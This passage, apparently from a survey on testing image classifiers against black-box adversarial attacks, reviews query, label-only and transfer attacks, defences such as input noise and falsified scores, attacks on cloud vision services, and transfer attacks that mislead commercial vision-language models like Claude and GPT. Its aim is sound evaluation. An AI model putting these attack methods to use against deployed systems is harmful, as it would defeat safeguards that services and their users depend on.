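Take an imaginary image with two colour values and a margin of 1.5. Raising the first value by one step lowers the margin by 0.3, and raising the second by one step increases it by 0.1. The tester doesn't know this and tries two patterns with δ = 1:

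| Pattern | Margin along the pattern | Margin against it | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 1.3 | 1.7 | (−0.2, −0.2) |
| (+1, −1) | 1.1 | 1.9 | (−0.4, +0.4) |
| Average | | | (−0.3, +0.1) |

The average is exactly right, so the tester raises the first value and lowers the second. With a budget of four steps, the margin falls to 1.5 − 1.2 − 0.4 = −0.1 and the target mislabels the image. A tester who had stopped after the first pair of queries would have raised both values, reached a margin of 0.7 and recorded the image as robust.

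In a real image, every pair mixes the effects of all the colour values, so a usable estimate takes many more pairs. Uesato and colleagues varied the number of pairs when attacking an undefended ImageNet ResNet-50 at a budget of 2/255. SPSA left 29% accuracy with 256 pairs per step, 2% with 2,048 and none with 8,192. With the smallest number of pairs, the same attack therefore overestimated robustness by 29 percentage points. Their main experiments used 8,192 pairs for up to 100 steps, or as many as 1.6 million queries per image. They tested PixelDefend on only 100 images because it was so slow to run.

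*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating the gradient. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, randomly raising or lowering each colour in a stripe by the full budget. It then picks a random square, shifts each colour inside it up or down by the full budget, and queries the target once. If the margin has fallen, the attack keeps the change; otherwise it discards the change and tries another square. The squares start at 5% of the image's area, about 50 by 50 pixels on an ImageNet input, and shrink on a fixed schedule.

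Squares work well because convolutional networks scan an image through small square filters, and a square patch fully covers more filter positions than any other rectangle of the same area. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the changed pixels at random instead, the attack needed an average of 339 queries to fool a standard ResNet-50, compared with 73 for squares. With a perturbation budget of about 13/255 and a limit of 10,000 queries, Square Attack fooled both that network and a VGG-16 on every image. The initial stripes, applied before any search, fooled the VGG-16 on at least half of the images.

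Both methods decide how to change the image by comparing the target's outputs, whereas a transfer attack uses a surrogate's gradient. A random search can still get stuck or run out of queries, so the result remains an upper bound on the classifier's robustness.

### All scores, a few scores or a label

SPSA and Square Attack need the value of the margin. If the target returns only a label, an attacker can't tell whether the margin is shrinking until the label changes. Label-only attacks therefore usually start with a heavily altered image that the target already misclassifies, and move it towards the original while keeping it misclassified.

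Label-only attacks are much slower than attacks that see every score. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only targeted attack succeeded about 20% of the time with 10,000 queries, while targeted attacks that saw every score succeeded almost always. A tester who had only labels would conclude that the classifier resists about 80% of targeted attacks, when it resists almost none from someone who sees the scores.

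Many commercial services return scores for only the top few labels. This hardly restricts untargeted attacks, because the correct label has the top score until the attack succeeds. Targeted attacks are harder, because the target label may not be in the list. Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for this situation, so they adapted Square Attack to it. With only the top score visible and up to 100,000 queries, their version clearly beat the published attack, but SignFlip, a label-only attack, beat theirs over most of that query range.

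An attacker who sees a score can ignore it, so the extra information can't make the best possible attack worse. SignFlip uses only labels yet beats the attacks built for top scores, which means those attacks don't yet make full use of the scores. Testing with them alone would overestimate robustness, and the simplest remedy is to run the label-only attacks as well.

### Counting queries

Reports on query attacks usually average the number of queries over successful attacks only. This can make a weak attack look efficient, because the average leaves out the difficult images on which it failed. In one of Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiments on Inception-v3, with an ℓ2 budget, the SimBA attack averaged 651 queries and Square Attack averaged 1,100. But SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images that every attack in the comparison broke, SimBA averaged 647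 queries and Square Attack 352.

The query limit also affects the robustness score. RobustBlack limited Square Attack to 1,000 queries per image, which may explain part of its gap to AutoAttack on the adversarially trained ResNet-18. With far more queries, Square Attack can come close to the best white-box results. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it 50 times per image, with up to 20,000 queries each time, on a well-known adversarially trained MNIST network. The network's accuracy fell to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% under the best white-box attack at the time.

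An attacker with surrogates can save most of these queries. ODS-RGF's designers had compared their surrogate-assisted attack with plain Square Attack. Suya and colleagues revisited that experiment and added a simple alternative, which builds adversarial images on the four available surrogates, submits them, and runs Square Attack only where those images fail.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
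|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Surrogate images first, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

If the images left over for Square Attack were of average difficulty, the first attempt must have worked on about 95% of images. That would fit TransferBench's finding that surrogates matter more than query refinement.

All three success rates are close to 100%, so the target looks equally weak under each attack when queries are unlimited. The choice of attack matters much more under a query limit. An average of 117 queries means that fewer than a quarter of the images needed 500 or more, whereas with an average of 2,317, all of them could have. A defence that holds up against plain Square Attack at 500 queries may therefore fail against an attacker who also uses surrogates and has the same limit. Surrogates would save fewer queries against an adversarially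 trained target if they were all standard networks, since few of the adversarial images made on them would transfer.

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found a similar advantage when it compared 29 query attacks. The strongest attack using the classifier's scores and the strongest using only its labels both relied on surrogates to guide their queries.

### When the attacker with less information wins

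A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is among the warning signs of gradient masking, since a white-box attacker can do everything a query attacker can and has the gradient as well. Andriushchenko and colleagues give a striking example. Their target was an MNIST network that had undergone adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes, and they attacked it with an ℓ2 budget of 2.5:

| Attack | What the attacker uses | Robust accuracy |
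|---|---|---|
| PGD, one starting point | Weights | 69.2% |
| PGD, 100 starting points | Weights | 36.0% |
| SignHunter | Scores | 94.9% |
| SimBA | Scores | 75.8% |
| Bandits | Scores | 32.4% |
| Square Attack | Scores | 2.4% |

Square Attack's result shows that PGD was failing. But a tester who had picked SignHunter or SimBA for the check would have seen PGD ahead, as expected of a white-box attack, and might have accepted 69.2% as sound. SignHunter did badly because its ℓ2 version tries only the corners of a small cube inside the permitted region. A clear win for a query attack is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but a loss may only mean that the query attack was weak too. Attacks that estimate gradients from small changes to the input can also fail on a masked model for the same reason as PGD.

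When a query attack beats a white-box attack by a small margin, the result is only weak evidence of gradient masking. On another adversarially trained MNIST network, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 92.58%, while the best published white-box attack reduced it to 93.33%. Two imperfect attacks could easily differ by that much without any masking.

Uesato and colleagues used a more sensitive version of the check, comparing the final margin on each image rather than just counting failures. This also identifies images on which one attack came much closer to success than the other. For their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, SPSA and PGD reached similar margins on almost every image, consistent with the network's similar accuracy under the two attacks.

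### Noise in the input

Query attacks compare answers that differ only slightly, so random noise can hide the difference. In the two-value example, the first pair of margins was 1.3 and 1.7. Noise of up to 0.5 on each could reverse their order and make the tester step the wrong way. A service that re-encodes or resizes uploads can also obscure small nudges.

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) reports, from tests of eight attacks, that adding a little noise to each query can "neutralize most query-based attacks". In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021), Qin, Fan and colleagues studied the same idea and judged that the earlier work had overestimated the effect. They found that the effect depends on the size of the defender's noise relative to the attacker's nudges. An attacker can respond with larger nudges, and when these were as large as the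 noise, NES, an attack closely related to SPSA, failed on almost no images. But large nudges give a poor estimate of the gradient, which limits this response. On ImageNet, raising the nudge size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

The attacker can also submit the same image several times and average the answers. Qin and colleagues tested this with a fixed total of 10,000 queries, so that more repeats left fewer steps for the search. These are the shares of images that each attack failed to break:

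| Attack and dataset | No repeats | 5 repeats | 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, CIFAR-10 | 30.1% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| Square Attack, ImageNet | 35.3% | 20.0% | 17.1% |
| Bandits, ImageNet | 60.4% | 52.3% | 49.0% |
| NES, ImageNet | 76.2% | 77.5% | 78.1% |

Qin and colleagues conclude that averaging has a limited effect. That is fair for NES, but averaging cuts Square Attack's failure rate by more than half on both datasets. The NES figures also overstate the strength of the defence, because the nudges in this experiment were 20 times smaller than the noise. When Qin and colleagues tuned both the nudges and the repeats in the attacker's favour, NES failed on 24.5% of images against an ImageNet ResNet-50 protected by noise. Square Attack failed on 10.1%, compared with none when there was no noise, so it still succeeded on about nine images in ten.

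Noise helped more when the network was already fairly robust. Adding it to an adversarially trained ResNet-50 raised Square Attack's failure rate from 15.9% to 38.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.6% to 58.15%.

None of these figures includes attacks that use surrogate models. Qin and colleagues left them out on the grounds that they usually assume access to the target's training data, which outsiders seldom have. Yet surrogates trained on public data are easy to download, and an attacker can build an image on one without the sequence of comparisons that the noise disrupts. The noise might still spoil some of those images, but a test with plain query attacks doesn't show how many.

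Random noise has one advantage over a fixed clean-up of the image. *PuriDefense* (2024) reports that DISCO, a purifier that always treats the same image in the same way, had lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than no defence at all under Square Attack with 2,500 queries. The paper proposes a randomised purifier as the alternative, so this is not an independent test of DISCO. Still, a purifier that removes perturbations built on an undefended classifier can evidently make it easier to find adversarial images by querying the combined system.

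### Altered scores

Other defences leave the image alone and falsify the scores. The best known is Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, which changes the reported margin but never the label. The original version raised the reported margin wherever the true one fell, so attackers trying to lower the reported margin raised the true one. A reviewer pointed out that attackers could aim for a higher reported margin instead. In the version published after that, the reported margin alternates between moving with the true one and moving against it.

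Two teams broke that version in 2026 with much the same tactic, switching between lowering and raising the reported margin whenever progress stalled. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) found that the tactic cut accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 61.7% to 41.5%, so the ordinary test had overestimated robustness by at least 20 percentage points. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports that attack success improved by more than 35%.

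Both teams propose replacements that also preserve the label. One makes the reported margin jump between two branches so that neither direction is reliable, and the other multiplies the network's raw scores by a random factor. Dashtbani and colleagues report that their method improves robustness to Square Attack by up to 80%. Both teams also tested their methods against adaptive attacks they designed themselves, but AAA's designers had considered an adaptive attacker too, so independent tests will be better evidence about the new methods than these first results.

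A defence that never changes a label leaves every adversarial example in place, so its worst-case robust accuracy is the same as the undefended classifier's. It does not affect label-only attacks, as Fu and colleagues and Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge. Transfer attacks must also be unaffected, because they use no scores from the target. The defence can hinder only attackers who rely on the scores. A service whose customers do not need scores could get much of the same protection by returning only labels.

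Brunner (2022) developed an efficient query attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* and ran it against a range of published defences. Many added no robustness. A few gave a tangible benefit, but no classifier withstood the attack completely.

Other defences try to detect the long runs of similar images that query attacks produce. Research in 2026 found that, under stronger tests, attacks succeeded against several of these detectors, whose designers had claimed a 0% attack success rate.

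## Do laboratory results hold for real online services?

Attack success rates often change against real online services, but a low rate there is no better evidence of robustness than a low rate in the laboratory. Most of the tests described so far used networks that researchers had downloaded. A commercial image-recognition service trains its network on private data, uses a different list of labels, and may resize or compress each picture before the network receives it. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, sent tens of thousands of adversarial images to four such services. The average attack caused errors on only 6% to 23% of the images, depending on the service.

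### Four services and 36,000 images

Mao and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition, Alibaba's Aliyun and Baidu Cloud. They started with 200 photographs from ten ImageNet classes for object recognition, and 200 portraits for gender recognition, which Google did not offer. Combining nine attacks with surrogate models that differed in architecture, depth and training gave 180 settings. Each setting produced an adversarial version of every photograph, for a total of 36,000 images per task.

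The budget was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25/255, which is more than six times the 4/255 used in the RobustBlack benchmark. Mao and colleagues concede that people can notice mild noise at this level. In the object recognition results below, the first two columns are averages over the settings with ResNet surrogates.

| Service | Right label lost | Surrogate's wrong label returned | Right label lost under random noise |
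|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

For gender recognition, the average error rates ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%, depending on the service and the person's gender.

Random noise did better than the average attack on all four services. Mao and colleagues made the noise by moving every colour value up or down at random by the full budget, drawing up to 1,000 patterns per image until one fooled the surrogate. Noise is normally a poor attack, but three of the nine attacks look for the smallest change that fools the surrogate, so they leave much of the budget unused. The overall (ℓ2) size of the change had a correlation of more than 0.8 with the error rate.

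The averages therefore describe what Mao and colleagues call "inexperienced attackers", who choose a setting at random. Their regression on a further set of tests with VGG surrogates implies that a better choice, the one-step attack FGSM built on a VGG-16, would cause errors on roughly 45% of images at Google and 29% at AWS. These are rough estimates, because the regression simply adds the effects of the service, the attack and the surrogate. Even so, someone who took AWS's 7.1% as a measure of its vulnerability would underestimate it by about 20 percentage points.

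Other kinds of attack had already succeeded much more often against commercial services. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) tested image detectors on five cloud platforms, including those of all four of these companies. Image-processing attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and attacks that first divide the image into meaningful regions succeeded more than 90%. Those attacks used the services' answers and changed the images in other ways, so the rates are not directly comparable with Mao and colleagues' results.

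### When the service has different labels

An ImageNet classifier picks one of 1,000 labels, but a cloud service returns several labels from its own list, each with a confidence score. AWS Rekognition labeled a photograph of a baseball "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). A tester who checked only the top label would record an error, even though nobody had attacked the image.

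Mao and colleagues reviewed the labels each service gave the clean photographs and listed by hand those they would accept for each class. They ignored labels with confidence below 50% for AWS and Google, but used a 10% threshold for Alibaba and Baidu because the Chinese services give many of their labels low scores. An attack succeeded if no acceptable label remained above the threshold.

The threshold and the list of acceptable labels both affect the score. Suppose an attack lowers "Baseball" from 79% to 40% and removes every other acceptable label. The service has failed if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 10%. A list that is too short makes a service look weaker than it is, because sensible answers count as errors, while a list that is too broad makes it look stronger. Mao and colleagues' lists accepted "Sports" for a baseball, so their test would not count an attack that made the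 service misidentify the ball as a tennis racket but still return "Sports".

When a service returns several labels, a targeted attack can succeed even if the service also returns the correct label. Aliyun returned the surrogate's wrong label for 9.7% of images but omitted the correct one for only 6.4%. Mao and colleagues advise against ranking the services by these figures, which depend on ten classes, handmade lists and different thresholds.

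### Which laboratory rules failed

One piece of laboratory advice is to use a simple surrogate. In object recognition, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well against the services. In gender recognition, the 18-layer network did better by one or two points. Among VGG networks, VGG-16 raised the error rate by 7.8 points compared with VGG-11, while VGG-13 and VGG-19 made almost no difference.

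Mao and colleagues conclude that a surrogate of suitable depth works better than simpler or deeper ones. Their results better support the weaker claim that depth is a poor guide to choosing a surrogate. An advantage that appears at 16 layers but not at 13 or 19 could easily be a quirk of one trained network. The results also don't refute Demontis and colleagues, who measured a surrogate's complexity by how variable its loss is. Mao and colleagues counted layers and parameters instead, because measuring that variability on large surrogates takes too much computation.

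In laboratory tests, Su and colleagues (2018) also found that adversarial images built on VGG networks transfer well to all the other networks, while images built on other networks rarely work outside their own family. Against the cloud services, no architecture dominated. The cloud comparison used only one network from each of three families, so it can show that VGG's dominance is not universal, but it provides little evidence about which families are best.

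The laboratory ranking of attacks carried over better to real services. FGSM's error rate was 7 points higher than that of PGD, its iterated version, and 12 points higher than that of an attack that minimises the size of the change. FGSM also beat its iterated version on the undefended networks in the third section. Mao and colleagues recommend trying FGSM first when testing a service. That is reasonable advice for choosing among their nine attacks, but they did not test any momentum attacks, which beat FGSM on the same undefended networks.

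Adversarially trained surrogates made little difference either, adding about one point in object recognition and subtracting about two in gender recognition. But Mao and colleagues used an early training method from 2016, so their result is weak evidence about the robust surrogates that worked well at large budgets in later research.

### Do papers overestimate attacks?

A laboratory test can also make a classifier look weaker against outsiders than it is, if it gives the attacker something an outsider would not have.

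Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2025) argue in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* that many researchers who study query attacks add the perturbation directly to the array of numbers that enters the network. An outsider has to upload an image file, and rounding or JPEG compression can remove part of the perturbation. When Bandits, one of the query attacks from the previous section, estimates the gradient, it even uses colour values below 0 or above 255, which an ordinary image file cannot store. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström give the details of their experiments in *Distributed Black-box Attack* (2022).

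Resizing gives the laboratory attacker another advantage. A service shrinks a large photograph to the size its network needs. Researchers who perturb the image after this step assume that the attacker knows that size. They also make the search easier, because there are fewer pixels to perturb. A 1024 by 1024 photograph has about 21 times as many pixels as the 224 by 224 version that a typical network receives.

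To measure the effect, Wu and colleagues built an online service, DeepAPI, which runs three public ImageNet networks. They attacked 1,000 images, one from each ImageNet class, both through the service and directly on the networks. The budget was 0.05, or about 13/255, with at most 1,000 queries per image. SimBA succeeded on only about 5% of images either way. Square Attack succeeded less often through the service and needed more queries. Bandits succeeded much less often through the service, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the resizing. When a service shrinks an image, it ignores many of the original pixels, so changing them reveals nothing about the gradient.

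Using the same networks in both conditions is a good way to isolate the effect of encoding and resizing, but the experiment does not measure the robustness of any commercial service. Wu and colleagues timed queries to the commercial services Google Cloud Vision and Imagga but ran their attacks against DeepAPI.

Attacks on online services are slow. Each query takes between half a second and two seconds, so 1,000 consecutive queries take 8 to 33 minutes per image. One set of experiments on 100 images took 120 hours, and 1,000 images could have taken more than 50 days. Sending queries for several images at once made the attacks about five times faster. The delay also encourages testers to allow fewer queries, which makes the service look more robust.

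Query attacks have worked on a commercial service. *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports a 95.2% success rate against Clarifai's content-moderation models, using around 200 queries and one minute per image. The researchers chose the images themselves, so the rate may not be typical.

### A robust service or an unsuitable attack?

There are two possible explanations for the lower success rates on DeepAPI. Resizing and compression may make the system harder to fool, or they may only hinder attacks that ignore them. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, tested the second explanation by comparing ordinary label-only attacks with versions adapted to the preprocessing. Their target was an ImageNet ResNet-18. They measured the average ℓ2 size of the change that each attack needed,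 so a smaller number means a stronger attack. These are the results for HopSkipJump, an untargeted attack:

| Preprocessing | Attack that ignores it | Attack adapted to it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | not applicable |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrinking from 1024 to 224, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrinking from 1024 to 224, blending pixels (bilinear) | 25.5 | 6.0 |
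| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| SwinIR, a neural denoiser | 24.4 | 10.5 |
| Compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

A short calculation explains the third row. The service keeps one pixel in every 21 and discards the rest. An attack that ignores this spreads its changes over all the pixels, so the sum of the squared changes is about 21 times as large as it needs to be. The ℓ2 size is the square root of that sum:

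$$3.6\times\sqrt{\frac{1024^2}{224^2}}\approx16.5.$$

Shrinking the images gave the network essentially no protection, since the adapted attack needed a change of only 3.7, almost the same as with no preprocessing. But a tester who used the ordinary attack and allowed changes up to a size of 5 would probably report that the system is robust.

In targeted tests with shrinking and with JPEG compression, the size of the change levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and the ordinary attack did not match the adapted one even with more queries. An attacker also doesn't need to know the preprocessing in advance. Sitawarin and colleagues identified it on models hosted by Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models. This took an average of about 50 queries for common resizing settings and 632 for arbitrary ones.

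The JPEG result is the most misleading for a tester. Compression appears to make the network more than twice as hard to fool under the ordinary attack. But with the adapted attack, fooling the system with compression took a smaller change than fooling the network alone, so compression may have made it easier to fool.

Preprocessing may still give some real protection. Sitawarin and colleagues write in their abstract that the adapted attacks are as effective as attacks on the model alone. Their results support this for cropping and the simplest form of shrinking, but not for neural compression or for several steps in a row. With shrinking, cropping and JPEG compression combined, a targeted attack needed a change of 283.1 when it ignored the preprocessing and 153.7 when adapted, compared with 19.1 on the network alone. The gap between 153.7 and 19.1 could mean that the combination protects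 the network, or that a better attack would close the gap.

Wu and colleagues therefore list two kinds of mistake. Using colour values that no image file can hold is a real error, because no outsider could submit them. Perturbing an image after resizing overstates what an outsider who doesn't know about the resizing can do, but it may be close to what one who has worked it out can do. The drop on DeepAPI is evidence about the three attacks as released, but only weak evidence that online services are robust.

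Preprocessing may matter less for transfer attacks, which do not need to detect small differences between answers. When Li and colleagues restored the usual resizing and cropping, average accuracy under attack rose by less than two points. Compression could have a larger effect. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) describes it as a routine step that can greatly weaken adversarial images.

### Knowing the target's data and classes

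Transfer tests may give the attacker a different advantage. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, report that in nearly all the earlier attacks they reviewed, the surrogate and the target were trained on the same photographs and used the same list of classes. An outsider who attacks a private service has neither the training data nor the list.

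They collected about two million images from Flickr, Google and similar sources, and used some of them to train surrogates that recognised 2, 14 or 25 classes. They then trained another network to generate perturbations that fool these surrogates, and tested these perturbations on three public ImageNet networks, the target networks. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with surrogates trained on the same data and the same 1,000 classes as the targets. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost.

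| Surrogates used together | Separate data, 25 classes | Same data and classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 53.89 | 57.80 | 3.91 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 57.13 | 67.50 | 10.37 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 58.11 | 71.93 | 13.82 |

Shared data and classes raised the scores, as Jalwana and colleagues argue, but attacks without them still did 81% to 93% as much damage. The difference may also have other causes. The public ImageNet surrogates were trained on far more images, which may have made them better surrogates.

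The effort put into the surrogates mattered more than the knowledge they shared with the targets. When the two shared no data or class list, attacks using a single two-class surrogate lowered the targets' accuracy by 20.51 points, and attacks using four 14-class surrogates lowered it by 61.02. That 40-point difference is about three times the largest difference in the table. A tester who avoids shared data to be realistic, but uses only one crude surrogate, will badly overestimate the target's robustness.

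The results are also noisy. When Jalwana and colleagues reversed the roles and used ImageNet surrogates to attack their own networks, 14-class targets lost 43.87 points and 25-class targets lost only 27.31 to the same three surrogates. A different group of surrogates did more damage to the 25-class targets. The 3.91-point difference in the first row of the table could therefore be due to chance.

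These results make it unlikely that missing data and labels alone explain the low averages on the four cloud services. A bigger reason is probably that Mao and colleagues used one surrogate at a time and mostly weak attacks.

### Commercial models that describe images

More recent tests target commercial vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in free text. In the usual attack, the tester alters a photograph until several open image encoders (the networks that turn pictures into numbers for such models) represent it much like a second, unrelated picture. The tester then asks the commercial model to describe the altered photograph. The attack succeeds if the description fits the second picture.

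Free text makes the labelling problem worse, since there is no list of labels to match. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) attacked 15 models from seven companies using 1,000 pairs of pictures and a budget of 16/255. Each model described both the altered photograph and the second picture. GPT-4o then rated the similarity of the two descriptions, and any rating above 0.5 counted as a success. A stricter threshold could only lower the success rate, so rates from papers with different thresholds or judges are not comparable.

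Comparisons within a single paper are more useful, and they show large gains in attack success over a short time. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) reports that its method had a targeted success rate of 26% on Claude 3.5, compared with 7% for an earlier method, M-Attack. The fooling rate, a looser measure, rose from 52% to 67%. A tester who used M-Attack would have reported that Claude 3.5 withstood 93% of targeted attacks, at least 19 points too high.

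Attacks have made similar gains on newer models. Yuan and colleagues' attack beat M-Attack-V2, the strongest earlier attack in their comparison, by 12.3 points on Claude Opus 4.6 and 10.0 on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by less on models from OpenAI and Google. In October 2026, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* also reported that its attack consistently outperformed earlier ones on both open and commercial models.

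In each case, the team that compared the attacks had also designed the winning one, and may have run the older attacks with poor settings. That would exaggerate the progress, but the newer attack's success rate would still put an upper limit on the model's robustness. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) found that direct transfer attacks in their default form are less effective on commercial models, and attributed this to the larger gap between surrogate and target. It therefore gave every method several surrogates and random changes to the input in its commercial tests.

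It is unclear whether newer commercial models are harder to fool. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on its successor, Claude 4.7. By contrast, *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found that the GPT-5 versions of OpenAI's smaller models were more robust than the GPT-4.1 versions. It used a different task, altering both an image and its caption and asking the model whether they matched.

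High success rates on these models do not show that attacks survive the resizing that Wu and colleagues describe. Yuan and colleagues reduced their photographs to 224 by 224 pixels before attacking them, so the commercial models had no large image to shrink. An attacker who can upload a picture of any size can also shrink it first, but one who has to alter a full-size photograph still faces the resizing that weakened the attacks on DeepAPI.

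## How can a misleading score change a deployment decision?

A weak test can lead a company to deploy the worse of two defences. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the guided denoiser beats an adversarially trained network under the basic I-FGSM attack but loses to it under the stronger GRA attack, with the same surrogate, images and budget. A company that tested only with I-FGSM could therefore choose the denoiser.

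### One choice, five attacks

Suppose the company has two rules. It deploys a classifier only if at most 10% of attacked images get a wrong label, and when it compares two classifiers, it prefers the one with the lower error rate. These are the benchmark's error rates for five attacks, all built on a standard ResNet-50:

| Attack | Guided denoiser | Adversarially trained network | Passes the 10% limit | Preferred |
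|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 5.9% | 39.7% | Denoiser | Denoiser |
| MI-FGSM | 17.9% | 40.6% | Neither | Denoiser |
| VMI-FGSM | 47.5% | 41.9% | Neither | Adversarially trained network |
| GRA | 73.6% | 49.7% | Neither | Adversarially trained network |
| OPS | 98.1% | 60.9% | Neither | Adversarially trained network |

Adding momentum to the basic attack is enough to make the denoiser fail the limit, but the denoiser still ranks first. A tester needs a stronger attack to get the ranking right than to find that the denoiser fails the limit. Of the benchmark's 27 gradient-based attacks, only four let the denoiser pass the limit, but 17 rank it first. A tester who picked one of the 27 at random and went by the ranking would probably choose the denoiser.

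I-FGSM almost always fools its own surrogate, so the tester gets little warning that the score is misleading. However, a misleading score doesn't always change the decision. I-FGSM understates the adversarially trained network's error rate by at least 21 points, but even the understated rate exceeds the 10% limit.

The gap is even wider when the attacker needs one particular wrong label. The denoiser never gave the chosen label under a targeted attack called IDAA, so it would pass any limit on the attack's success rate, but it gave that label on 86.8% of images under L2T. The adversarially trained network gave the chosen label on 0.1% of images under IDAA and 0.2% under L2T, but on 45.2% under OPS. A tester using IDAA would have had a warning that the attack was weak, because it succeeded on only 34.3% of images even against its own surrogate.

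### Errors that need no attacker

The ranking under GRA isn't enough to choose a classifier either. The benchmark also counts images that a classifier gets wrong without any attack, and these seem to make up almost all of the adversarially trained network's 39.7% error rate. Across the 27 attacks, that network's error rate ranges only from 39.7% to 49.7%, while the undefended Swin's ranges from 15.7% to 88.3%. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues tested another adversarially trained network, PGD at the same budget did not raise its error rate.

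If the adversarially trained network's clean error rate is about 39.7%, GRA makes it misclassify only 17% of the images it had got right. The denoiser's clean error rate is presumably no higher than 5.9%, so GRA causes errors on at least 72% of the images the denoiser had got right. Adversarial training is clearly the better defence here, but this adversarially trained network classifies ordinary photographs poorly.

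Which one makes fewer mistakes overall depends on the share of images that are hostile. Call that share $h$, and use 5.9% and 39.7% as the clean error rates. The two classifiers make equally many mistakes when

$$5.9(1-h)+73.6h=39.7(1-h)+49.7h,$$

which gives $h\approx0.59$. The adversarially trained network makes fewer mistakes only if more than 59% of all images are hostile.

If one image in 100 is hostile, the denoiser mislabels 6.6% of all images and the adversarially trained network mislabels 39.8%. A company would prefer the adversarially trained network only if a wrong label on a hostile image did about 140 times as much harm as one on an ordinary image. That ratio is far too high for a service that sorts holiday photographs, but plausible for a filter that people have strong reasons to evade. The company could also reject both and look for an adversarially trained network with fewer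 ordinary errors. It can't weigh these options properly if it believes that the denoiser's error rate under attack is 5.9%.

### From rates to successful attacks

A classifier mislabels 59 of every 1,000 adversarial images if its error rate is 5.9%, but 736 if it is 73.6%. The difference matters most when a company decides which other safeguards to keep.

Suppose a human reviewer catches 90% of the classifier's wrong labels on hostile images. At the error rate measured with I-FGSM, the reviewer would prevent about 53 errors per 1,000 hostile images, and a manager might decide that this isn't worth a salary. At the rate measured with GRA, the same reviewer would prevent about 662. The weaker I-FGSM test makes the reviewer look less than a tenth as useful as they would be against GRA.

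Attackers can also try again. If each try succeeds 5.9% of the time and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of ten works is

$$1-(1-0.059)^{10}\approx0.46.$$

Even if the misleading score were correct, a persistent attacker would have nearly an even chance of success. If each try had a 73.6% chance of success, at least one of three independent tries would succeed 98% of the time.

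Real tries are seldom independent. Resubmitting the same image to a deterministic classifier gives the same result. Ten versions of one photograph built on the same surrogate tend to fail together, and some photographs are harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack always works on 5% of photographs and has a 0.95% chance of working per try on the rest. The success rate for a single try is still 5.9%, but at least one of ten tries succeeds on only about 14% of photographs.

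An attacker can also do better than 46%, and one who switches from I-FGSM to GRA after the first failure will do much better. Attempts are closer to independent when the attacker can submit ten unrelated photographs and needs only one to get through, or when the defence is randomised.

### What laws and standards require

A legal minimum for attack strength would stop a company from treating 5.9% as a pass. The EU's AI Act does not set one in its article on robustness. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Their security measures must address adversarial examples "where appropriate" and suit the circumstances and risks. The article does not specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a maximum error rate. Instead, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks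 and measurement methods.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which the European Parliament and Council adopted in July 2026, sets their start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their designers change them significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Article 15 will not cover the many image classifiers that are not high-risk.

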